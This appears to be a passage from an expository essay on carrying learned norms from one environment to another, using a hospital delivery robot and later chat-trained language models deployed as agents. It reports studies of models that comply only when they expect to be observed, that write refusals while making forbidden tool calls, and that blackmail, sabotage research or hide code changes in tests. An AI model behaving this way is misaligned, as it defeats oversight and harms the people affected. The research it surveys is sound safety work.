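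More wristband counts would only make the 18% more precise. Watching how often porters slow doesn't help either. If porters in B follow the same rule as in A and a tenth of patients are frail, they slow for 60% of patients with a band and 31% of those without. But hurried porters who slow for 63% of frail patients and 9% of sturdy ones would produce the same percentages in a hospital where half the patients are frail. Near-collisions would occur on 2.1% of passes at normal speed in one case and 4.3% in the other. The designer can draw a conclusion from that difference only by assuming that nothing else about Hospital B, such as darker corridors, affects near-collisions.

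The designer could distinguish the two explanations by collecting a different kind of data. A nurse who examined 20 patients with wristbands in Hospital B would expect about 10 to be frail under one explanation and 19 under the other. The designer could also ask who gets a wristband there. Without any such information, the designer couldn't rule out that both the share of frail patients and the wristband rule had changed, and would have to work with bounds of 1 to 9 points on the risk that slowing could prevent.

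### Overlap

Designers can check overlap for recorded features by listing the kinds of situation in the target and counting how often each occurs in the source. The number of kinds grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, so 2,000 passes by patients average about two per combination, even before the designer separates slow passes from fast ones.

Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, say it is extremely challenging to get demonstrations for all tasks and contexts. In their example, a privacy norm applies when a household robot enters a bathroom, where someone may be present, but not when it enters the kitchen. Their method learns a separate reward for each norm and a function that predicts from the context which norms apply, which reduces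 computation. In a simulated party, an agent trained this way learned to serve guests who wanted a drink and avoid those who didn't. The method assumes that the demonstrators comply with the norms and that the context is independent of the task. The function still has to extrapolate to contexts that no demonstrator faced.

A count of zero can also mean either that a case is rare or that it never occurs in that environment. If none of the 2,000 passes involved a wheelchair user, wheelchair users could still account for about 0.15% of passes, in which case more records would eventually include some. But if Hospital A keeps wheelchairs out of those corridors, collecting more records there won't help.

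### "Safe while it holds"

Checking recorded features does not cover the ones that nobody thought to record. In Hospital A, a nurse walked along with the porters to take notes. In Hospital B, nobody will follow the robot. Consider two rules:

- R₁: slow down near patients.
- R₂: slow down near patients while a nurse is taking notes.

Every pass in the nurse's records D fits both rules equally well, so P(D | R₁) = P(D | R₂). Bayes' rule then gives

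P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂).

The records don't change the relative odds of the rules, however many passes they include. In Hospital B, the rules disagree about every patient. A rival rule of this kind is possible whenever some feature, such as a wall color or a brand of trolley, is always present in the source and absent in the target. Under that rule, the robot behaves safely only while the feature is present.

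Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that the Sun rising every day so far does not logically imply that it will rise tomorrow. They also show that if a learner has seen the outputs for m of n possible inputs, and there are k possible outputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For any unseen input, these functions divide evenly among the k outputs. The robot might consider whether a patient is nearby, whether the floor is marked and whether a nurse is present, which gives eight possible situations. The records cover only the four with a nurse, so 2⁴ = 16 rules for when to slow down fit them. Eight of these rules make the robot slow down for a patient on unmarked floor when no nurse is present, and the other eight don't.

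*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) applies the argument to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its behavior. The paper calls an episode observed if behavior in it affects training, evaluation or deployment. Two policies that behave identically in every observed episode get the same training score, even if one complies with a norm only when it expects to be observed.

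More varied data would solve this problem for most features. A second hospital could have different walls, and porters in Hospital A could work without the nurse while a ceiling camera recorded them. But the feature "someone is recording this pass" is true of every record, including the camera's. Baum and colleagues make the same point about tests disguised as ordinary use. Scoring such a test makes it an observed episode, so these tests add to the observed set without sampling anything outside it.

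This result concerns what data can prove, and it becomes a practical danger only under further conditions. A rule can depend only on what its follower can detect. If porters cannot distinguish passes with a hidden camera from passes without one, they cannot treat them differently, so the camera's records are evidence about the unrecorded passes too. Baum and colleagues therefore assume that a policy can predict better than chance whether it is being observed, and that some of its work goes unobserved. The designer can also restrict what the robot detects. If its policy receives only speed and distance to the nearest patient, it cannot make its behavior depend on a nurse.

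### Whether simplicity can decide

Whether R₁ is simpler than R₂ depends on the language used to write the rules down, so the common reply that learners should prefer simple rules doesn't settle the choice between them. If the robot's software had a built-in feature for "a patient under observation", R₂ would be as short as R₁. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any preference among hypotheses amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. Choosing the language that has worked best so far doesn't remove the difficulty, because their count applies equally to a series of past learning problems and the next one.

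R₁'s advantage may be modest even in a language that suits it. Suppose 512 features were constant in Hospital A. Naming one of them takes 9 bits, and adding it to R₁ as a condition takes, say, one more. If the learner halves a rule's prior weight for every extra bit, each conditional rule gets 1/1,024 of R₁'s weight, but all 512 together get half of it. R₁ therefore has two thirds of the total, and further records from Hospital A cannot increase its share. The risk in Hospital B is smaller than the remaining third suggests, because many of the 512 features will also be present there and cause no trouble.

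Ebtekar and colleagues defend a different preference, for hypotheses that are accessible given everything the learner already knows. Their ideal learner considers all programs that can draw on this background information, q, and gives short programs more weight. For any sequence of data x and any rival predictor with program p, they prove that, up to a constant,

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x).

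The left side is the ideal learner's total prediction loss minus the rival's. The right side is the information about x that the rival's program contains beyond q. So a rival can do much better only if its program already contains information about the data that the learner lacked.

This is a good reason to use such a learner if one has to guess, but the guess is still risky. The learner is incomputable, and Ebtekar and colleagues say that accurate predictions are not certain. The bound also applies to total loss over a sequence, not to each prediction. If the learner favors R₁ over R₂ by 1,024 to 1 and R₂ turns out to be true, it loses about 10 bits on the first pass without a nurse and then corrects itself. That loss is small over thousands of predictions, but a patient may get hurt if the robot relies on that first prediction.

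Baum and colleagues argue that, in actual neural networks, a bias toward simplicity favors unconditional compliance, while a bias toward reusing abilities from earlier training favors conditional compliance, since the network can already distinguish contexts. They leave open which bias is stronger.

Experiments on language models show that learners sometimes adopt a conditional rule. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on examples that showed an unwanted trait, each preceded by an instruction asking for that trait. When tested without the instruction, these models showed the trait much less than models trained on the same examples without it. The instruction was constant throughout training, but it also gave an explanation for the trait, so its constancy may not have caused the difference.

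Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with fixed, arbitrary prompts can also keep a learned trait from appearing when those prompts are absent. Rephrasing the prompts during training effectively reduced this effect. However, Anthropic reports that irrelevant changes to the training prompts have a much smaller effect than an explicit request for the behavior, and *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* finds that explicit requests have a larger effect than placebo prompts. An irrelevant constant feature can therefore become a condition of learned behavior, though usually a weaker one than a meaningful instruction. The success of rephrasing suggests that designers should vary such features where they can, instead of relying on the learner to adopt the simpler rule.

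Knowledge of mechanisms is a better reason to choose between R₁ and R₂, because it can bear directly on the nurse's influence. A trolley's braking distance does not depend on whether someone is taking notes, so the effect of slowing should be the same without the nurse, unless she also warns patients. But her presence may well affect the porters' decision to slow, since people may take more care when someone is watching. This knowledge therefore supports carrying over the reason for slowing but casts doubt on carrying over the habit. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that identifying which mechanisms two populations share requires more knowledge than drawing one population's diagram, but they consider it a prerequisite for any justified transfer.

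### How the demonstrator chooses

Records of behavior can reveal some errors in the model of how demonstrators choose. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) simulated a caregiver that had to provide care if and only if the patient's latest signal gave consent. Each state included a signal only if the patient had just given it. A standard method for inferring rewards, which assumes that the best action depends only on the current state, acted wrongly on 30% to 70% of steps in each of 500 trials. Records of the caregiver's behavior contradict this assumption, because earlier signals help to predict its actions even when the current state is known.

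Adding the patient's standing preference to the state would correct the error. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that a designer who knows what to add practically knows the norm already. They instead search for norms written in temporal logic, which can express the consent rule, although the search would take a long time to find it. When they ran the search on agents that followed random rewards and no norm, it still returned norms, and an agent that followed those norms often earned nearly as much reward as the original. A norm can therefore predict behavior well even when the demonstrator is not following it.

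Other errors can't be detected from behavior. Porters who wanted near-collisions, but always chose the action that served their wishes worst, would leave the same records as careful porters. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that when a learner infers both a reward and a model of the demonstrator from the same behavior, degenerate solutions always exist, even if the learner prefers the pair that is simplest overall. Designers rule out the perverse porters using knowledge about people that no number of porters' records can replace.

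### Communities with different norms

A perfect account of what porters in Hospital A care about may still be wrong for Hospital B. Staff there might accept a minute's delay only if it prevents 6 points of risk, while 3 are enough in Hospital A. Porters in Hospital B who hurry past patients could be following this different norm, or they could share Hospital A's norm and be short of time. To tell which, the designer needs evidence from Hospital B, and can ask the porters, read the hospital's rules, or note whether anyone complains when a porter speeds past a patient.

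Some methods avoid the difficulty by making an assumption. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built learners that assume everyone around them follows one shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. Such a learner raises the probability of a norm when people comply with it, especially against their own interests, and lowers it when they violate the norm. It learns quickly because it can combine evidence from everyone it watches.

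In a simulated orchard beside a river, a learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms, five of which the agents practiced. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the five on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. It accepted a false ban on moving when more than 55% of the river was dirty, because regular cleaning meant that it never saw anyone move when the river was that dirty. It had only 40% confidence in a real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that no such duty existed. A robot learning from the porters' records could make both mistakes. It might infer a ban on entering a corridor that porters avoid only because it is a detour, or miss a duty to patients whom porters hurry past only because they have no time.

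The method cannot detect that two communities differ. If the designer pools records from a hospital where porters are expected to slow with records from one where they aren't, the learner must infer either that no such norm exists or that many porters break it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's norms can depend on a visible role, such as farmer or cleaner, so the designer could add the hospital as a role, but only if they have records from both hospitals.

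When agents all learn this way, their making the assumption can cause it to become true. Three simulated learners that started without norms gradually agreed on a set of them, many of which served no purpose. Porters in Hospital B already have norms, so the robot cannot rely on them to adopt its norms.

### Exceptions that nobody demonstrated

Communities can also share a norm but disagree about its exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of a ban on stopping on the road. One party exempts taxis that are in service, so that customers can get in and out. Law enforcement withdraws the exemption if there is a parking space nearby or the road is high-speed. Records of private cars fit all these versions equally well.

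The records often contain no example of an exception. If drivers have only been recorded waiting at working red lights, their records fit both a rule of waiting until the light changes and a rule of eventually crossing with care if it is stuck. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes a similar case, in which a car breaks down in a lane between a continuous line and a sidewalk. A vehicle that strictly obeyed the traffic rules would have to wait behind it, probably for hours.

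Missing exceptions of this kind make a machine too cautious, but a missing prohibition can make it dangerous. In *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026), a model learned from drivers who entered a crosswalk only on green and with no pedestrian within 3 meters. About 81 possible situations never occurred in the demonstrations. A classifier trained only on these drivers never flagged a car entering on green with a pedestrian on the crosswalk, because its training data contained no such case and the green light dominated its output. The developers added one expert-written rule.

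Even if the records contain an exception, it may look like a violation. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) describes a method that permanently discards a possible obligation after a single violation. An extended version keeps the obligation if compliance outnumbers violations by a set ratio. If one driver carefully crossed at a broken light, the basic method would discard the duty to stop at red and the extended one could treat the crossing as a lapse, so neither would learn the exception.

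Designers therefore usually obtain exceptions from people. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018), an instructor can tell a robot that it may handle all of Blake's possessions except a favorite pencil. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, describes traffic rules arranged as base rules with layers of exceptions, so that a monitor can recognize a justified violation. Both methods depend on people to think of the exceptions.

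A robot can work out some exceptions to norms if it has a penalty for each violation that reflects how serious it is. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), a robot with penalties set by its designers finds broken glass on the floor while a person is on the phone. It calculates that interrupting the call is less serious than letting the person walk into the glass, so it gives a warning.

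The delivery robot could reason in the same way. In the earlier reward example, slowing down in Hospital A loses 1 point for the minute's delay but avoids a 5-point penalty for near-collisions, so the robot should slow down. If it is carrying a defibrillator to a patient whose heart has stopped, a minute's delay might lose 50 points, and it should keep its speed. The robot can learn from the porters' reason to weigh delay against near-collisions. But the porters made only ordinary deliveries, so someone at Hospital B has to provide the penalty for delay in an emergency.

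## Setting bounds when exact transport is impossible

Until someone examines patients in Hospital B, the designer doesn't know how many of them are frail, and no transport formula gives the effect of slowing there. The evidence may still confine that effect to a range. If the benefit of slowing outweighs its drawbacks at every value in the range, the robot can follow the norm even though the exact effect is unknown.

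### The range the evidence allows

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, call a quantity partially transportable if the source data and the selection diagram put a limit on it. The upper bound is the highest value the quantity takes in any collection of structural causal models, one per environment, that fits the diagram and reproduces the source data. They define only the upper bound, but the lowest value across the same collections gives the lower bound.

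For example, in both models that ruled out a transport formula for polished floors, the target's records have X = 1 half the time and Y = 1 always. In the half where the demonstrator chose X = 1 anyway, setting X = 1 changes nothing, so Y is still 1. The records don't show what Y would have been in the other half if X had been set to 1. P*(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) therefore lies between 50% and 100%, and the two models give those two endpoints.

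Searching all models is feasible when every variable has a limited number of values, because hidden factors then matter only through how they make each variable respond to its causes. On any pass, a near-collision would happen at both trolley speeds, at neither, only at slow speed or only at normal speed. The porter also either slows or doesn't, so there are eight kinds of pass. Any model of speed and near-collisions, however complicated its hidden factors, can be described by eight shares, one for each kind of pass, that add up to 100%.

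These shares must reproduce the records from each source. If no selection node points at a variable, the shares of its possible responses must also be the same in source and target. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the best and worst values under these restrictions are the true limits.

But the number of possible responses grows very fast with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes has 256 possible responses, and one with five has more than four billion. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism with a neural network, using the same network for all environments that share the mechanism. They first fit the parts of the diagram that transport exactly and hold them fixed. They then train the remaining networks to fit the source data while maximizing the target quantity.

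### Three classifiers

In the main example from Jalaldoust and colleagues, an outcome Y depends on whether an odd number of ten causes are present, but a hidden factor reverses the result 20% of the time. In the sources, a variable W indicates almost perfectly whether this reversal happened. Another variable, Z, copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. The mechanisms that generate W and the ten causes may differ in the target. The table gives the published error rates of three classifiers, followed by the highest error that the example's equations allow.

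| Classifier uses | First source | Second source | One possible target | Worst possible target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% | 100% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% | 10% |

The first classifier has the lowest error in both sources, but in the worst target W always indicates the reversal incorrectly. The third does well everywhere, although Z is an effect of the outcome and not a cause. A robot choosing an action can't use the action's effects in this way, because they don't exist yet, and relying on them would repeat the brake-light mistake.

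The neural search found worst cases of only 90% for the first classifier and about 5% for the third. A search that stops before it reaches the true maximum makes a classifier look safer than it is, and the error can be large. In another example, with one cause X and an outcome Y, a classifier that predicts the opposite of X is wrong in at most about 11% of cases in either source. The search found a worst case of 18%, but the restrictions and probabilities printed for that example allow a target where the classifier is wrong 96% of the time. In 72% of cases in the first source, X is 1 and Y is 0, and Y might have been 0 whatever X was. If so, in a target where X is usually 0, the classifier would usually predict 1 when Y is 0. A designer who relies on a neural bound should check it against an exact calculation on a smaller version of the problem.

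### What an agent will do after a change

Designers may also want to predict how an agent, such as a porter or a trained robot, will behave in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the best action according to that model. It also assumes that the agent is grounded, meaning its beliefs about what each action does are correct in the training environment. An observer sees the agent's circumstances, actions and results but not its model, and models that make the same predictions in the training environment can make different ones in a new environment.

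Suppose the change fixes a variable Z at the value z, and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Under the agent's model, the chance of success from action d after the change is

- at least P_d(z, Y = 1);
- at most P_d(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d(z).

P_d describes the training environment when the agent takes action d. When Z already had the value z, the change makes no difference, so the old results still hold. In the remaining cases, which make up a share of 1 − P_d(z), the agent may believe anything. An observer can rule out an action only if that action's upper bound is below another action's lower bound. The full theorem also allows for what the agent observes before it acts.

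Bellot and colleagues apply this to an AI system that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. Those patients all recover under treatment 1, and half recover under treatment 0. In the new population, a second drug gives everyone high blood pressure. The system may believe that treatment 1 cures anywhere from 40% to 100% of these patients, and treatment 0 from 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so the system could choose either treatment. The next table shows how the range for treatment 1's advantage depends on what the observer knows.

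| What the observer knows | Advantage of treatment 1, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everyone will have high blood pressure, and the system is grounded | −40 to 80 |
| The same, but its beliefs may be slightly wrong | −55 to 88 |
| The same as the first row, but it pursues a proxy that is met in at least 90% of recoveries | −64 to 82 |
| The system is grounded, and 90% of patients will have high blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −55 to 100 |
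| Something about blood pressure will change | −100 to 100 |

The last row is an instance of a general theorem. If the agent learns that a mechanism will change but not how, no amount of observed behavior rules out any action. The bounds are also uninformative if nothing connects the agent's real goal to the one the observer measures. Some beliefs can never be inferred from behavior alone. For example, Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't tell from an agent's behavior whether it believes its decisions would turn out equally well for people if they belonged to a different group.

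Even a fully specified change can leave the observer unable to rule out anything. If the action doesn't affect Z, z must have held in more than half of the training cases, and in a much larger share when the actions' effects differ only slightly. Suppose porters care only about avoiding near-collisions, and Hospital B keeps its lights permanently dimmed. In Hospital A, the lights are dimmed on a share p of passes, and on those passes near-collisions follow 1% of slow passes and 6% of the rest. To rule out that porters would stop slowing in Hospital B, the observer needs 0.05p > 1 − p, so the lights must have been dimmed on more than 95% of passes in Hospital A.

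Causal knowledge can replace most of that evidence. If a timer controls the lights in Hospital A, nothing affects both the lights and the risk, and the dimmed passes show directly what permanent dimming would do. Porters who know about the timer will keep slowing, however few dimmed passes there were. Bellot and colleagues show that weaker causal knowledge also narrows the range. Watching an agent grounded in several environments narrows it too.

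### The robot's interval

In Hospital B only one number is missing. If a share q of patients is frail, slowing prevents

9q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 8q

points of risk. With q entirely unknown, that is between 1 and 9 points. If the ward managers are confident that between 10% and 50% of patients are frail, it is between 1.8 and 5. The cost of slowing, expressed in the same points, then determines the decision.

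| Cost of slowing | Frail share unknown | Frail share between 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | Measure frailty | Keep the norm |
| 3 points | Measure frailty | Measure frailty |
| 6 points | Measure frailty | The reason for slowing fails |

A rough estimate from the managers is enough to decide two of the three cases. In the middle case, the designer only needs to know whether the frail share is above or below 25%.

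These ranges treat Hospital A's rates as exact. If slowing might prevent anywhere from 7 to 11 points for a frail patient, the narrower range widens to 1.6 to 6 points, and a harm of 6 points no longer clearly exceeds it. The ranges also assume that both hospitals have the same flooring.

An imperfect sensor may be enough to measure frailty. Deng, Kyrki and Baumann (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability*, show how to recover the share of a hidden yes-or-no factor from a yes-or-no proxy:

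q = (share flagged in the target − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

The camera in Hospital A flagged 80% of frail patients and 20% of sturdy ones. If the same camera flags 26% of patients in Hospital B, then the share of frail patients there is q = (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 10%, and slowing prevents 1.8 points. The formula works only if the camera's error rates are the same in both hospitals. Hospital B can check this by having a nurse examine some of the patients the camera flags and some it doesn't.

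### Using source data to guide trials

The designer could instead let the robot try both speeds in Hospital B and learn from the results. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action, sees its reward, and tries to keep its regret low. Regret is the total shortfall in reward compared with always taking the best action.

Source data can make such learning worse if the learner treats them as target data. In simulations by Deng and colleagues, a hidden factor was more common in one environment than in the other. Learners that carried over the source's reward estimates unchanged kept losing at a steady rate, while learners that started with no data lost less and less per trial.

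When exact transport is impossible, *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) carries over bounds instead. Its method uses the source data and the selection diagram to compute a range for each action's reward in the target. It then drops any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound. During the trials, it chooses the action with the highest plausible reward, keeping that estimate within the computed range.

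In one simulation with four actions, the source data showed that one action's average reward was at least 0.83 and that two others could not exceed 0.80. The method therefore never tried those two. Over 50,000 trials its regret was 48, compared with 130 for a method that used the causal diagram but no source data. In a second simulation the bounds excluded no action but still cut regret to 39% of the comparison method's, and in a third they cut it to 55%. Park and Lee have since corrected parts of the theory and recomputed experiments in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*. Their guarantee on regret holds only if the source bounds are valid, so a missing selection node could lead the method to discard the best action permanently.

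Low regret doesn't make trials safe. If each unit of reward were a pass without a near-collision, a regret of 48 would mean 48 additional near-collisions. Methods of this kind are also optimistic by design, so they favor actions that might turn out well, including the least-tested ones, which a careful person near patients would avoid.

Trials are a poor way for the robot to learn how many patients are frail. Slow passes have a 1% risk of near-collision whether or not the patient is frail, so only passes at normal speed are informative. If 10% to 50% of patients are frail, 1,000 passes at normal speed would cause 28 to 60 near-collisions, compared with 10 at slow speed. The resulting estimate of the risk would be accurate only to within about 1.2 percentage points, barely enough to tell a frail share of 10% from one of 25%. A nurse who examined 100 patients could estimate the frail share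 to within about 9 percentage points without endangering anyone.

The ranges also help decide whether a trial is acceptable. The designer should not try an action if the worst risk the evidence allows is too high, or if a single bad result could not be undone. An experiment on an intermediate step, such as whether patients step out when an empty trolley slows at a safe distance, may supply the missing number instead.

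### Worst case or average

If nobody can measure frailty before the robot starts, the designer can choose the action with the best worst case. Suppose slowing carries a penalty of 4.5 points, and the remaining risk brings the total for a slow pass to 5.5, whatever the frail share. The total for a pass at normal speed is between 2.8 and 6, depending on that share. The robot slows because 5.5 is better than the worst case of 6 at normal speed.

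The other option is to average over the possibilities. If every frail share from 10% to 50% is equally likely, moving at normal speed loses 4.4 points on average, and the robot shouldn't slow down. This is the better policy for a company that supplies robots to many hospitals whose frail shares really are spread that way. Slowing down in all of them would lose 1.1 more points per pass, on average, than moving at normal speed.

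If the designer thought the share had to be either 50% or 10%, and that 50% was nine times as likely, slowing would prevent 4.7 points on average and be worthwhile again. But those weights are hard to justify. Jalaldoust and colleagues offer a version of their method that assigns probabilities to models and updates those probabilities with data. However, the source data can't update the probabilities for mechanisms that may differ in the target, so these come from the analyst's starting assumptions.

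Worst-case choice needs no weights, and it can protect against misleading cues. Jalaldoust and colleagues trained classifiers on images of digits whose color matched the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. In the worst target, the classifier from ordinary training was wrong 95% of the time, and the one from invariant risk minimization was wrong 65% of the time. Their own method repeatedly finds the worst target for the current classifier, generates data from it and retrains on all the targets found so far. The classifier relied on color at first. The method then found a target with the colors reversed, and retraining eventually produced a classifier that relied on the shapes of the digits. Its worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible on this task. The comparison favors their method because it used the selection diagram and the others did not.

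But a worst-case choice depends heavily on where the range ends. If the designer allowed for a hospital where every patient is frail, the robot would slow down whenever doing so lost fewer than 9 points, although such a hospital may not exist. The designer can also combine the two approaches by comparing averages only among actions whose worst case is tolerable. If Hospital B accepts near-collisions on at most 5% of passes by patients, the robot can't use normal speed until a count shows that no more than 37.5% of the hospital's patients are frail.

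## Applying the procedure to language models trained in chat and deployed as agents

Hospital designers have few chances to experiment near patients, but developers of language models can copy a model and run it in any environment they can build. One norm they can test this way is not helping with harmful requests.

A chat model learns this norm in two stages. Developers first train it on example replies, including refusals, then use ratings of its own replies to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Later they deploy the model as an agent. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, gives the model documents and messages, carries out the tool calls it writes and returns the results, often over many steps. Chat is the source environment and agent work is the target.

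### The quantity and the diagram

The developer could try to carry over the habit of writing refusals, or the constraint that harmful actions must not happen. An agent can keep the habit and break the constraint by writing "I can't help with that" and calling the tool anyway, so the constraint matters more. Let V be 1 if any step of a run contains a forbidden action. For harmful requests, the quantity to carry over is then

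P*(V = 1 | do(tools on)).

In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) similarly describe agents as sequences of actions and intermediate results that lead to an outcome. They too start by asking whether an effect is identifiable.

The diagram has six variables.

| Variable | Direct causes | Selection node |
|---|---|---|
| Request | None | Yes, because people ask agents for different things |
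| Format | None | Yes, because long documents and many steps replace a short exchange |
| Tools | None | Yes, because chat has none |
| Signs of being tested | Format, tools | Yes, because real use lacks some of the cues in tests |
| Apparent intent | Request, format, tools | No |
| Action | Request, apparent intent, format, tools, signs of being tested | Yes, as a precaution |

A two-headed arrow also joins format and tools, because developers usually change both at once. Apparent intent is how harmful the request looks to the model.

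The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, are the same in both environments, so the same input gives the same distribution of outputs. A diagram that captured the whole input would therefore need no selection node on the action. This diagram includes one because its few variables cannot capture everything in an input of many thousands of words.

Suppose the summary were good enough to drop that node. With r for the request, f for the format, t for the tools and e for the signs of being tested, the transport formula would be

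P*(V = 1 | do(t)) = Σ P(V = 1 | r, f, t, e) P*(r, f, e | do(t)),

where the sum runs over r, f and e. The first factor has to come from the source, but chat records contain no case with tools on. This is a failure of overlap, and more chat data cannot repair it. The developer has to run the model with tools.

### The same requests in chat and with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) did this with five open-weight models in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each model every request both in chat and with tools. They used twenty fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it requested protected health data. The last column covers runs with a safety reminder in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

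| Model | Refusals in chat | Unsafe calls on the refused requests | Unsafe calls with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refuse equally often in chat, but Qwen makes more than twice as many unsafe tool calls on the requests it refused. Command R's figure is low partly because it seldom uses tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

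These results are evidence about the selection nodes for format and tools together. The prompts in the tool condition include requests for specific tools, while the chat prompts mention none, so the wording could explain part of the gap. The experiment also stopped at the model's first response and did not execute the tool calls, so it provides little evidence about long runs.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares models given the same wording with and without tools. Two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, handled bank transfers under a $1,000 limit and were told not to split larger sums. In one case, a model without tools declined to move $2,000, but with tools it sent $1,000 twice. On plain requests, Llama broke or tried to break the rules in 63% of runs with tools, and Mistral did so in none. When the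 prompt presented the transfer as an internal adjustment, the rates were 85% for Llama and 76% for Mistral. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, while Mistral did so in up to 18% of runs, depending on the kind of prompt.

This design isolates the selection node for tools, but it compares words with actions. A model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer, even if it might make one with tools. The comparison would be fairer if the model without tools were asked to write out the exact transfers it would make. The norm tested is also a spending limit rather than a refusal to help with harm.

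A model can refuse in writing and still make the forbidden call in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 in 17,420 runs. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals accompanied a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the system prompt moved the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. This result is relevant to the format node. The study had no chat condition without tools, so it cannot show what adding tools changes. Some of the forbidden calls may also have been lookups the model made before deciding to refuse.

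*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a smaller gap for models that process images as well as text. With tools, their rate of failing to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. The gaps vary too much between models and tests for any standard correction to convert a chat refusal rate into a rate for agents.

### When training in chat improves agents

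In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested transfer by training models to refuse harmful requests in plain text and then measuring their tool calls. The training set had 80 harmful requests with refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges, and no example involved a tool. The tests used different harmful requests and a tool that fetched a web page. The share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points in three models. All three still called the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests.

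In the other four models, the training damaged ordinary tool use, so their drop in harmful calls isn't evidence that the norm transferred. The only harmless task was summarizing a page, so the results don't rule out that even the three successful models became less likely to carry out unusual requests in general. Each model had only one training run. The results bear on the selection node for tools and show that a norm learned without tools can sometimes govern tool use.

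Withholding a call does not always prevent harm either. Before this training, Mistral 7B rarely fetched the page for a harmful request, but in 64.5% of the runs without a call it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge.

The best evidence for transfer concerns a broader norm. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime when given the chance. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. Training it on examples of the assistant behaving well in about 10,000 similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant's replies in the training examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

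Training on a small set of chat conversations worked even better. Users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant explained what it recommended and why. The rate fell to about 1%. Reaching that rate with training text resembling the tests took 28 times as much text. Claude had rewritten the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants the model to have. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%. A norm taught with its reasons thus carried over much better than demonstrations of the habit alone.

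Kutasov and colleagues also added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to other chat training. Misbehavior in the agent tests then fell faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task. In the diagram's terms, this restores a little overlap, since the source now contains cases with tools present.

These results are relevant to the nodes for format and tools, but they do not show whether the model behaved better because it recognized the fictional situations as tests. Training on situations like the tests improved results on the tests but not on a separate, broader audit, while training on the advice conversations improved both. After the original blackmail tests had largely stopped producing failures, Anthropic reported new failures in simulated deployments, such as agents altering records or hiding a code change.

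### How training can select a conditional policy

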